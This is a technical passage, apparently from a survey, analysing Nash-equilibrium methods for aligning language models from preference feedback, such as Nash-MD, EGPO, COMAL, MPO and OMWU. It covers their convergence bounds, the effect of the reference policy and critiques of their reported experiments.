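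These are large gains, but the main comparison did not include Nash-MD as a baseline. The derivation of INPO's loss assumes a training pair of two random responses, but in the experiments the model wrote eight responses per prompt, and a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons selected the best and worst as the pair. Removing the KL penalty toward μ lowered the AlpacaEval score by only one point, so the penalty that defines the regularized game accounts for little of INPO's lead.

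### Looking ahead before each step

Extragradient methods change the opponent in a different way. Cen, Wei and Chi developed one in 2021 for games with an entropy penalty, and Zhou and colleagues adapted it to preferences as Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO). Each update first computes where OMD would go next. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against that look-ahead policy, q_t. With b(q) again standing for the best reply to q in the regularized game,

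log q_t(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log b(π_t)(y) + constant,

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log b(q_t)(y) + constant.

In the running example, with π = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), η = 2 and τ = 0.25, the look-ahead is the OMD result, (0.372, 0.380, 0.248). Response y1 does best against the look-ahead, whereas y2 did best against π, so the real step ends at (0.415, 0.330, 0.255). Its divergence from π* is about 0.110, compared with 0.116 after the Nash-MD step and 0.155 after the OMD step.

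The look-ahead also removes the error floor that Nash-MD has with a constant step size. If the policy has reached π*, both the look-ahead and the real step stay there, because π* is the best reply to itself. Nash-MD would usually move away, because its opponent is always partly μ.

To see why EGPO also converges, take logarithms of the real step, average them under q_t and under π*, and subtract. The preference terms cancel because the game is symmetric, which leaves

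KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t) − ητ KL(q_t, π*) − (1 − ητ) KL(q_t, π_t) + KL(q_t, π_{t+1}).

Only the last term can increase the divergence. It measures how far the real step lands from the look-ahead, and the two differ only because the opponent moved from π_t to q_t. When η is at most 2, Pinsker's inequality therefore limits the term to (η/2) KL(q_t, π_t). The third term cancels it whenever η ≤ 1/(τ + 1/2), and then

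KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*, π_t).

In Nash-MD's proof, the corresponding error is a fixed multiple of η², no matter how close the policy is to the equilibrium. Here the error depends on how far the policy moves in each update, so it goes to zero as the policy converges.

EGPO has the same contraction factor as OMD, 1 − ητ, but can take much larger steps when regularization is weak. At τ = 0.008, the limit on the step size η is about 1.97 instead of 0.032, and each update at that limit removes at least 1.6% of the divergence instead of 0.026%. Reducing the divergence from 62.5 to 0.01 takes about 550 updates, compared with 34,000 for OMD. Each EGPO update scores responses against two opponents rather than one, so OMD needs roughly 31 times as many win-rate calculations as EGPO.

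Zhou and colleagues' own theorem requires much smaller steps. It limits η to 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. For a language model, n is so large that this limit would be practically zero. The n comes from a cruder inequality than the one above. In simulations with ten responses and τ = 0.1, they used a step about twice the theorem's limit, and EGPO still converged geometrically.

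An implicit step goes further and scores responses against the policy that the update is about to reach:

π_{t+1} = the policy that maximizes P(π ≻ π_{t+1}) − τ KL(π, μ) − KL(π, π_t)/λ.

A similar calculation shows that this update multiplies the divergence by at most 1/(1 + λτ) for any step size λ > 0. But π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the update, so each step requires solving another game. EGPO's look-ahead approximates the solution with little computation.

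The next table shows how much a small deviation from the equilibrium of the three-rater cycle changes per update, with a uniform μ and τ = 0.008. The step size of the implicit method is λ.

| Update | Step size 0.1 | Step size 1 | Step size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMD | shrinks 0.08% | shrinks 0.33% | grows 7.4% |
| Nash-MD | shrinks 0.08% | shrinks 0.34% | grows 6.5% |
| EGPO | shrinks 0.08% | shrinks 1.3% | shrinks 14% |
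| Implicit step | shrinks 0.08% | shrinks 1.2% | shrinks 13% |

The choice of algorithm hardly matters when the step size is small. When it is large, OMD and Nash-MD overshoot as they circle the equilibrium, while EGPO and the implicit step move toward it because they respond to the opponent's anticipated next policy.

### Noisy comparisons

These rates assume exact win rates. When the estimates contain random errors, Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO with a constant step satisfies

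expected KL(π*, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π*, π_0) + 4σ² log(3n)/τ,

where σ² measures the size of the errors. For a single comparison scored 0 or 1, σ² is at most 1/4, and averaging k comparisons divides it by k. With three responses and τ = 0.25, the second term is 8.8 for single comparisons. Bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 880 comparisons for each response in each half of the update.

Smaller steps do not reduce this term, so the analysis implicitly assumes batches that grow during training, as Tiapkin and colleagues point out. But the bound is probably too pessimistic. Once the look-ahead policy is fixed, the errors in the second half of the update average to zero, so they cancel to first order. A proof that uses this has an added error proportional to η² per update, which shrinking steps can remove.

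Nash-MD already has this property, since its inequality holds on average even with single random comparisons. EGPO's advantage is therefore largest when a preference model supplies accurate probabilities. With raw human votes, both algorithms need either many comparisons or shrinking step sizes, and shrinking step sizes give both a rate of 1/T.

### When preferences are nearly transitive

Many preference games are also easier than the worst case. If P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 were exactly a difference of scores, f(y) − f(y'), the game would reduce to maximizing f. Let d be the largest error in this formula over all pairs, when f is chosen to minimize that error. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves a convergence rate that depends on d instead of the overall strength of the preferences.

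Its algorithm looks ahead as far as possible. The opponent is b(π_t), the full best reply to the current policy, and the policy then takes a penalized step against that opponent, as in magnetic mirror descent. With the largest step the theorem allows, each update multiplies the divergence by at most

1/(1 + τ²/d²).

In general d can be as large as 1/2, which gives an improvement of 0.026% per update at τ = 0.008, the same as in the OMD theorem. In the three-rater cycle d is 1/6, and the improvement rises to 0.23%. For three responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the preferences are almost linear in the scores, so d is only about 0.0046 and each update cuts the divergence to a quarter of its previous value.

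The right step depends on d, so the paper gives a way to estimate d from triples of responses. For each triple, the method computes P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) + P(z ≻ x) − 3/2, which is zero for an exact difference of scores. The largest absolute value over all triples is between d and 3d, but with billions of possible responses, a sample of triples could easily miss it. When d is smaller than τ, repeatedly jumping to the best reply converges without the penalty toward π_t, so the geometric mixture is not needed either.

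The paper also examines the sequence of best replies starting from μ when d is small. The first is ordinary RLHF with each response's win rate against μ as its reward. The second adds the main effect of the cyclic part, and later ones add only smaller corrections. On such data, a better equilibrium solver can improve the final policy only slightly, even if it converges much faster.

The published guarantees for exact updates compare as follows.

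| Method | Opponent | Bound on KL(π*, π_t) | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of π_t and μ | 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates | Shrinking steps |
| INPO | π_t | 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates | Shrinking steps, bounded log-ratios |
| Magnetic mirror descent | π_t | Factor 1/(1 + λτ) per update | λ ≤ τ/L² |
| EGPO | Look-ahead from π_t | Factor 1 − ητ per update | η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1) |
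| Markov-chain paper | Best reply to π_t | Factor 1/(1 + λτ) per update | λ ≤ τ/d² |

### EGPO against Nash-MD

Zhou and colleagues first compared the algorithms in games with ten responses and random preferences, which are small enough to calculate every update and the exploitability exactly. EGPO converged geometrically at all three regularization strengths they tried. Its lead was greatest at τ = 0.01, and OMD did about as well under stronger regularization. Nash-MD approached a limit at a geometric rate and then levelled off. Nash-MD-PG converged only when τ was large.

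Nash-MD does plateau, but the choice of mixture weight exaggerates the effect. The researchers used a weight of 0.125, the best value in the original language-model experiment. The tabular algorithm sets the weight to ητ, which is 0.0002 at τ = 0.01 and their step size of η = 0.02, or 625 times smaller. Since the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the weight, Nash-MD with its prescribed weight would have levelled off much closer to π*.

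The comparison also puts Nash-MD-PG at a disadvantage because it used the same step size as the tabular methods. A policy gradient multiplies the change in each logit by the response's probability, which averages 0.1 in a game with ten responses. Its updates were therefore about ten times smaller, and a method that converges slowly can appear not to converge at all over a fixed number of steps.

For the language-model test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters as the reference policy and another copy as a judge. They treated the judge's preferences as the ground truth for both training and evaluation. They trained all the methods for ten epochs on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with τ = 0.1. For each method, they kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against μ and compared these with one another.

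| Method | Best win rate against μ | EGPO's win rate against the method |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |
| Online IPO, pairs from the current policy | 66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| OMD, trained by regression | 72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Nash-MD, trained by regression | 72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |

The two Nash-MD rows use the same game and mixture weight, but one trains with the policy gradient and the other with the online IPO loss that reproduces the tabular update. Zhou and colleagues attribute the 18-point difference to the loss, but the sampling and the trainer also differed. For the regression methods in the table's last three rows, they approximated uniform sampling by raising the temperature to 2 and restricting each token to the ten most likely choices. Nash-MD-PG sampled normally, at temperature 1. It also ran on Hugging Face's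 trainer, where they found and fixed a bug that made the trainer sample from the wrong policy when training with small adapter modules.

Nash-MD-PG barely learned in this test. Its win rate against μ stayed between 52.0% and 55.2% in all ten epochs, whereas in the original summarization experiment it beat its reference policy about 98% of the time. The models, tasks and judges differ, but a result this flat suggests the settings didn't suit the algorithm. All the methods shared one learning rate, and Zhou and colleagues do not describe tuning it for each.

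Nash-MD trained by regression rose from 56.7% after the first epoch to 72.9% after the tenth and was still improving when the test ended. EGPO reached 62.5% after one epoch and 74.4% after three. EGPO clearly learned faster at the shared learning rate, but it is less certain whether it would also reach a higher final percentage.

In direct comparisons, EGPO scored 53% to 56% against Nash-MD and 51% to 53% against MPO. Each figure comes from 1,000 comparisons, so its standard error is at most 1.6 points if the comparisons are independent. But they cover only 100 prompts, with ten pairs of responses for each, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Each method was also trained only once. EGPO's lead over MPO could easily be due to chance, but its lead over Nash-MD is moderate evidence that it is the better method.

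The win rates also don't show which policy came closest to π*, because they leave out the KL penalty. At τ = 0.1, EGPO's 77.4% win rate against μ is an improvement in the regularized game only if the policy's KL divergence from μ is below 2.74. A policy with a lower win rate and a smaller divergence could have a higher payoff.

Zhou and colleagues see evidence of non-transitive preferences, because MPO had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against μ but beat Nash-MD directly. This is inconsistent with Bradley-Terry scores for the policies, but it isn't a cycle, because every direct comparison fits a single ranking, with EGPO first, followed by MPO, Nash-MD, OMD, online IPO, Nash-MD-PG and μ. As in the original summarization experiment, there is no sign that the ability to handle cycles between policies made a difference.

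### Nash Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues use the implicit step instead of the look-ahead. At each stage of their proximal-point scheme, self-play solves the game with an extra penalty, weighted by σ, for moving away from the previous stage's solution. This is the implicit step with λ = 1/σ. Because the penalty is updated at each stage to use the latest solution, the scheme still converges to π*.

A larger σ makes each stage easier for self-play but reduces the progress it makes. A stage solved exactly divides the divergence from π* by at least 1 + τ/σ. With σ = 10τ, the ratio in the synthetic test, this factor is 1.1, and at that rate reducing the divergence from 62.5 to 0.01 takes about 92 stages. Tiapkin and colleagues' theorem for inexact solutions has a somewhat slower rate and adds an error of 2ε/τ², where ε measures how far each stage is from being solved. At τ = 0.008 this multiplies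 ε by 31,250, so each stage must be solved very accurately when regularization is weak.

The proximal method's main theoretical advance is a guarantee that covers policies with shared parameters, which the theorems for Nash-MD and EGPO do not cover. For a table of adjustable logits and a single prompt, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the equilibrium payoff grows like 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. For a suitable class of networks and many prompts, it grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons. The proximal method matches the rates of plain self-play without requiring a large τ.

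However, small changes in a network's parameters must cause only small changes in its policy, and the gradient may be close to zero only when the policy is close to its best reply. The second condition rules out the bad local optima that make neural networks hard to analyze. Tiapkin and colleagues verify it for policies stored as tables and for networks flexible enough to move the policy in every relevant direction, up to an approximation error. This condition would be hard to verify for a large language model.

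The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the stages with a moving-average anchor. Tiapkin and colleagues first tested it on synthetic games in which a random matrix stands in for the prompt and a neural network chooses from a fixed set of responses. Over 25 random seeds, Nash Prox reached a lower average exploitability than Nash-MD, EGPO, online IPO and online DPO. EGPO's look-ahead did not stabilize the network's training, and online DPO diverged. Every baseline's exploitability sometimes rose during training. Of the two comparisons that include Nash-MD, this one is better controlled because it measures distance from the equilibrium directly and repeats every run. However, the games are far simpler than language.

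The language-model test used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model supplied the preferences during training, and a separate 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model judged the results. Nash Prox beat its supervised starting point in 94.3% of comparisons, online IPO in 56.3% and online DPO in 53.4%. The 99.9% confidence intervals for the last two are ±1.7 points, so both leads are statistically significant. The intervals are about as wide as expected from several thousand comparisons alone, which suggests that they do not account for differences between training runs.

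Online DPO also beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons. This is surprising if solving the preference game is what matters, because online IPO has π* as its fixed point and online DPO in general does not. It also reverses the synthetic result, where online DPO was the method that diverged. The synthetic ranking is therefore weak evidence about how Nash-MD would have done in the language-model test. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of that test because the available code was too slow.

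### A different "Nash Mirror Descent"

In September 2026, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) introduced a different algorithm from Nash-MD under nearly the same name, Nash Mirror Descent (NMD). NMD doesn't train a model. For each prompt, it draws N responses from an existing model, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and computes how often to return each response.

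NMD starts with equal weights on the N responses and applies optimistic mirror descent, which uses the latest win rates both to update a running policy and to predict the next step. It has no geometric mixture and no KL penalty toward μ, so the original model only supplies the candidates. The KL terms in the update limit the size of each step, and the target is the unregularized equilibrium among the sampled responses. NMD returns the average of its policies instead of the last one. This average is easy to compute because each policy is a list of N probabilities.

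With 64 responses from a supervised Llama 3 model, NMD raised the win rate against the datasets' reference answers from 62.9% to 73.1% on summarization, from 44.1% to 67.8% on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer2, and from 23.9% to 46.7% on the instruction-following dataset UltraFeedback. A DeepSeek model judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as draws. Solving the same small game exactly gave slightly higher win rates: 73.5%, 68.8% and 48.8%.

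For every prompt, NMD generates 64 responses and makes 2,016 comparisons, whereas Nash-MD only has to be trained once. Hosseini and colleagues also prove a bound on exploitability, but both the bound and the number of responses it requires are inversely proportional to the smallest probability that the original model gives any response. For a language model that probability is so small that both become astronomically large, so the evidence for NMD is experimental. The main comparisons did not include Nash-MD, and NMD can only choose among responses that the original model produces.

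## How does the reference policy shift the solution, and can the shift be removed?

Nash-MD converges to a policy that still depends on μ. The regularized equilibrium satisfies

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ),

which keeps every probability within a factor of exp(1/τ) of its value under μ. When τ is very large this factor is close to 1, and the equilibrium is nearly μ.

If μ gives a response probability zero, so does the equilibrium, whatever the value of τ. As τ falls, the solution approaches an equilibrium of the original game restricted to the responses that μ can produce. Suppose that μ never produced y3 in the three-rater cycle. Since y1 beats y2, the solution would approach a policy that always answers y1, even though y3 beats y1 two-thirds of the time. Neural networks rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but in practice a response that training never samples is excluded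 nearly as effectively.

### The running example at several strengths

The table shows the regularized equilibrium for μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at several values of τ. The best reply to every policy except the last is to answer y3 every time.

| τ | Equilibrium over y1, y2, y3 | Win rate of y3 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (μ itself) | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 55.0% |
| 1 | (0.618, 0.276, 0.106) | 55.7% |
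| 0.25 | (0.646, 0.218, 0.136) | 57.1% |
| 0.05 | (0.489, 0.199, 0.313) | 54.8% |
| 0.008 | (0.353, 0.305, 0.342) | 50.8% |
| 0 (original game) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 50.0% |

Weakening the regularization does not always make the equilibrium harder to beat. At τ = 0.25, the equilibrium is easier to beat than μ, the model that training started from. The advantage of y3 is one-sixth of the gap between the probabilities of y1 and y2. Since y1 beats y2, mild optimization moves probability from y2 to y1 and widens this gap. y3 becomes common enough to make y1 a poor choice only at smaller values of τ.

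If the original game has several equilibria, μ also determines which of them the solution approaches. Let p be any equilibrium of the original game. In the regularized game π* earns at least 1/2 against p, so

P(π* ≻ p) − τ KL(π*, μ) + τ KL(p, μ) ≥ 1/2.

No policy beats an original equilibrium p more than half the time, so P(π* ≻ p) is at most 1/2, and KL(π*, μ) is at most KL(p, μ). The regularized equilibrium π* is therefore at least as close to μ as any original equilibrium, for every τ. As τ goes to zero, π* approaches the original equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from μ.

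### How badly can the equilibrium lose?

The same argument limits how often any opponent π' can win. Since π* earns at least 1/2 against π' in the regularized game,

P(π' ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ KL(π', μ) − τ KL(π*, μ) ≤ 1/2 + τ KL(π', μ).

An opponent diverges most from μ when it always gives the response that is least likely under μ. That divergence is log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest reference probability, so no opponent can win more than 1/2 + τ log(1/μ_min) of the time. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, states this bound and notes that it is uninformative once τ log(1/μ_min) reaches 1/2. In the running example, the bound is 51.8% at τ = 0.008, 61.5% at τ = 0.05, and over 100% at τ = 0.25.

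For a language model, the bound in terms of μ_min is almost always vacuous. An ordinary response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2 under μ, has total probability 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). Even at τ = 0.008, τ log(1/μ(y)) is 0.55 for this response. The minimum, μ_min, will be far smaller, so τ log(1/μ_min) will be larger still.

The limit in terms of KL(π', μ) is more useful, because many opponents are much closer to μ. An opponent that samples from μ but keeps only the best 1% of responses has a divergence from μ of log 100, or about 4.6, so at τ = 0.008 it can win at most 53.7% of the time. If it keeps only the best one in a million, the limit is 61.1%.

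An opponent that always gives one specific long response can do much better. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the 100-token response above to any other, and all other responses tie with one another. Against every opponent, the 100-token response then has a win rate 0.4 higher than the other responses do, so the equilibrium multiplies its odds by exp(0.4/0.008), or about 5 × 10^21. This raises its odds from 8 × 10^(−31) to about 4 × 10^(−9). The equilibrium still almost never gives this response, and an opponent that always gives it wins 90% of the time.

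But a good answer is usually one of many that are similarly good. If μ produces some answer of that quality once in a million attempts, counting all wordings, the same factor lets those answers dominate the equilibrium. The reference policy therefore does the most harm when it makes an entire kind of good answer extremely unlikely.

### What does weaker regularization cost?

A developer could simply choose a smaller τ, but Nash-MD's guarantee then weakens quickly because of the factor 1/τ² in its bound. By Pinsker's inequality, stopping after T updates adds at most 2/(τ√(T + 1)) to an opponent's win rate. The total advantage over one half is therefore at most

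τ log(1/μ_min) + 2/(τ√(T + 1)).

Reducing τ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With the best choice of τ, the sum is 2√(2 log(1/μ_min)) divided by the fourth root of T + 1. Halving the advantage takes 16 times as many updates.

Suppose we want to guarantee that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time in the running example. The best τ is about 0.011, and the original theorem requires 54 million updates. Using Hoeffding's lemma reduces this to 3.4 million. Many of these updates are due to the bound and the algorithm, since EGPO with the same τ needs only about 250 exact updates, each with two sets of win rates.

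Cai and colleagues describe two drawbacks of shrinking τ, even with a fast solver. To reach an error of δ, a developer sets τ in proportion to δ and runs about log(1/δ)/δ updates. The developer must therefore choose τ for a number of updates planned in advance, and the guarantee applies only to the final policy. Gradually reducing τ avoids this planning, but the best rate they cite for that approach is roughly T^(−1/4).

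Letting the mixture weight β decay to zero, as Munos and colleagues suggest for the neural version, does not remove the shift, because the KL penalty still keeps π* near μ.

### Is the pull worth removing?

The pull toward μ keeps the policy where the preference model is most accurate and near a model that may be known to be safe. It also favors fluent text, because μ gives gibberish very little probability.

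If the rare 100-token answer in the example were nonsense, and the preference model wrongly predicted that 90% of raters would prefer it, the calculation would be the same. The penalty would protect against this error because the equilibrium would still almost never give the answer. But the penalty suppresses responses that μ rarely produces whether they are excellent or the preference model merely overrates them. Removing it makes sense only if the preference model is reliable on text that μ would almost never produce.

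The main argument against the pull toward μ is that it lets μ's probabilities influence whose preferences count. In the three-rater cycle, the original equilibrium gives each rater's favorite response one-third of the time. At τ = 0.25, rater 3's favorite, y1, appears 65% of the time and rater 1's favorite, y3, only 14%. The raters are equally common, so this imbalance comes entirely from μ.

The regularized equilibrium is also no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time against every policy. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) call this guarantee robust alignment and make it their goal in *COMAL*. Wang and colleagues also object that the equilibrium of a penalized game may not reflect people's true preferences. The guarantee is less valuable than it sounds if the preference model is learned, because it covers the model's predictions and not the raters' choices. It also covers many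 opponents that nobody would deploy, such as one that gives the same long answer every time.

### Resetting the reference

COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) removes the shift caused by the reference policy in stages. It solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves the game again. The regularization strength τ can stay the same. The inner solver can be any method that converges to the regularized game's solution, and Wang and colleagues name Nash-MD as one option for the same scheme.

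To see why this works, let π_k be the reference at stage k and π_{k+1} the solution. The equilibrium equation gives

log π_{k+1}(y) = log π_k(y) + P(y ≻ π_{k+1})/τ + constant.

Averaging under any policy u and under π_{k+1}, then subtracting to eliminate the constant, gives

KL(u, π_{k+1}) = KL(u, π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}, π_k) − [P(u ≻ π_{k+1}) − 1/2]/τ.

If u is an equilibrium of the original game, the bracket cannot be negative, so each stage brings the policy closer to u by at least KL(π_{k+1}, π_k). Progress stops only when a stage leaves the policy unchanged, which requires every response to which the policy gives positive probability to have the same win rate against the policy.

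In the running example with τ = 0.05, the best replies to the first four solutions win 54.8%, 51.2%, 51.1% and 50.3% of the time. Near the uniform equilibrium, each stage removes about 79% of the remaining divergence. With τ = 0.25, each stage removes only 13%, so stronger regularization makes each game easier to solve but requires solving more games.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but their theorem gives no rate. It assumes that every stage is solved exactly and that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. The second assumption is implausible for language, because any response with positive probability in one equilibrium must win exactly half the time against any equilibrium. The initial model can produce gibberish, which would almost always lose.

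The identity above still gives a guarantee without that assumption. Summing it over K stages shows that an opponent u beats the average of the K solutions with probability at most 1/2 + τ KL(u, μ)/K. So for the average policy, K resets are at least as good as dividing τ by K. This guarantee doesn't extend to the last policy, and using the average would require storing every solution.

Resets also remove the protection that μ provides. In the example with the rare 100-token answer, every stage multiplies the answer's odds by 5 × 10^21, so it goes from practically never appearing in the first solution to appearing almost every time in the second. That is an improvement if 90% of raters really prefer the answer, but a failure if the preference model is wrong.

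The language-model test of COMAL used Qwen2-1.5B and instructions from UltraFeedback, with INPO as the inner solver. Training lasted up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through the data. For the first two passes, COMAL followed the same path as a lightly regularized INPO run. The researchers reset the reference policy at the start of the third pass.

| Opponent | Win rate of COMAL's best checkpoint |
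|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 74.5% |
| DPO | 70.6% |
| Iterative IPO, without a penalty toward μ | 55.9% |
| INPO, stronger regularization | 55.2% |
| INPO, weaker regularization | 51.3% |

The last row is the closest test of resetting the reference, but its lead is too small to be convincing. The test set, AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions, so the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. The researchers also cut the step size to a fifth after the reset for stability, so the reset is not the only difference. They scored the results with the same preference model they used in training, so the test measures how well each method did under that model, not whether people preferred the answers.

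The pull toward the reference policy μ was already small. INPO's weaker regularization setting corresponds to τ of about 0.0007. If INPO had reached the regularized equilibrium at that τ, an opponent would need an average KL divergence of about 20 from μ to win 51.3% of comparisons against it.

The iterative IPO run is some evidence for keeping a penalty. It improved fastest at first, then fell behind after one pass through the data while its answers quickly grew longer. But INPO's win rates also fell after five passes, so its fixed reference did not prevent deterioration.

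### MPO's moving anchor

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) uses the same idea. Wang and colleagues prove that if each regularized game's solution becomes the anchor for the next game, the solutions converge to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes that the initial policy gives every response some probability. A further theorem allows approximate solutions, which matters because a developer can't easily tell when a language model has reached equilibrium. In practice, MPO moves the anchor after a fixed number of iterations.

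Because MPO also freezes the opponent between resets, it may not converge. If each stage ran to completion, the result would be

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_k)/τ),

with win rates against the old policy instead of the new one. This is ordinary mirror descent on the original game with a step size of 1/τ, and Vojnović notes that such self-play never gets closer to an equilibrium that uses every response. Near the uniform equilibrium of the three-rater cycle with τ = 0.25, the divergence would grow by 15% per stage, whereas solving each game properly would reduce it by 13%. The problem may not show up in three or four stages, or when preferences are nearly transitive.

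In the safety experiment with Gemma, Wang and colleagues found that MPO, which moves its reference during training, did significantly better than a version with a fixed reference. This supports moving the reference, but it doesn't show that the gain came from approaching the original equilibrium. A fixed reference also limits how far a policy can improve on a simple objective such as safety, where cycles may play no part.

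Updating the reference policy did not noticeably damage the model's general abilities. After four rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's average score on six benchmarks had risen from 33.2 to 34.0. The largest decline on any benchmark was about 1.5 points, on a test of multistep reasoning.

### Learning without a penalty

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, drop the KL penalty altogether. They study optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), which keeps a main policy π_t and a look-ahead policy q_t:

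log q_t(y) = log π_t(y) + η P(y ≻ q_{t−1}) + constant,

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η P(y ≻ q_t) + constant.

Like EGPO, OMWU scores responses against a prediction of the next policy. It reuses the previous look-ahead's win rates to make the prediction, so each update needs only one new set. In the three-rater cycle with η = 2, each update near the equilibrium reduces the divergence by about 4%, and τ sets no lower limit on it.

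Chen and colleagues prove that after a burn-in period, the last policy converges geometrically to an equilibrium of the original game. The step size η times the largest value of |P(y ≻ y') − 1/2| must be below 1/2, which holds for any η below 1. Earlier work required a unique equilibrium. The new theorem allows many, but it assumes, as COMAL's does, that at least one of them gives every response positive probability.

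The reference policy μ can still affect the result if training starts from it. Under the theorem's assumption, OMWU converges to the equilibrium p with the smallest KL(p, π_0), where π_0 is the initial policy. If π_0 = μ, this is also the equilibrium that the regularized solution approaches as τ goes to zero. Removing the penalty therefore removes μ's influence completely only when the equilibrium is unique.

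The theorem's guaranteed speed of convergence depends on ε, the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium. The exponent in the convergence rate is proportional to ε³, and the bound on the burn-in period contains n²/ε⁶ for n responses, which is at least n⁸ because ε is at most 1/n. Chen and colleagues believe that neither bound is tight, but both are too loose to be useful for the number of responses a language model can produce. Cai and colleagues also cite a proof that OMWU's last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. This is compatible with the new theorem because the theorem's constants can be arbitrarily small.

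The experiments used randomly generated games, with 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for neural networks. OMWU converged geometrically in all the tabular games, while methods with τ = 0.001 stalled at an exploitability that depended on τ. With neural networks, OMWU also did better than the other methods. Most of these games were constructed to satisfy the theorem's assumption, so the results show little about preferences that rule out some responses. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test OMWU on a language model.
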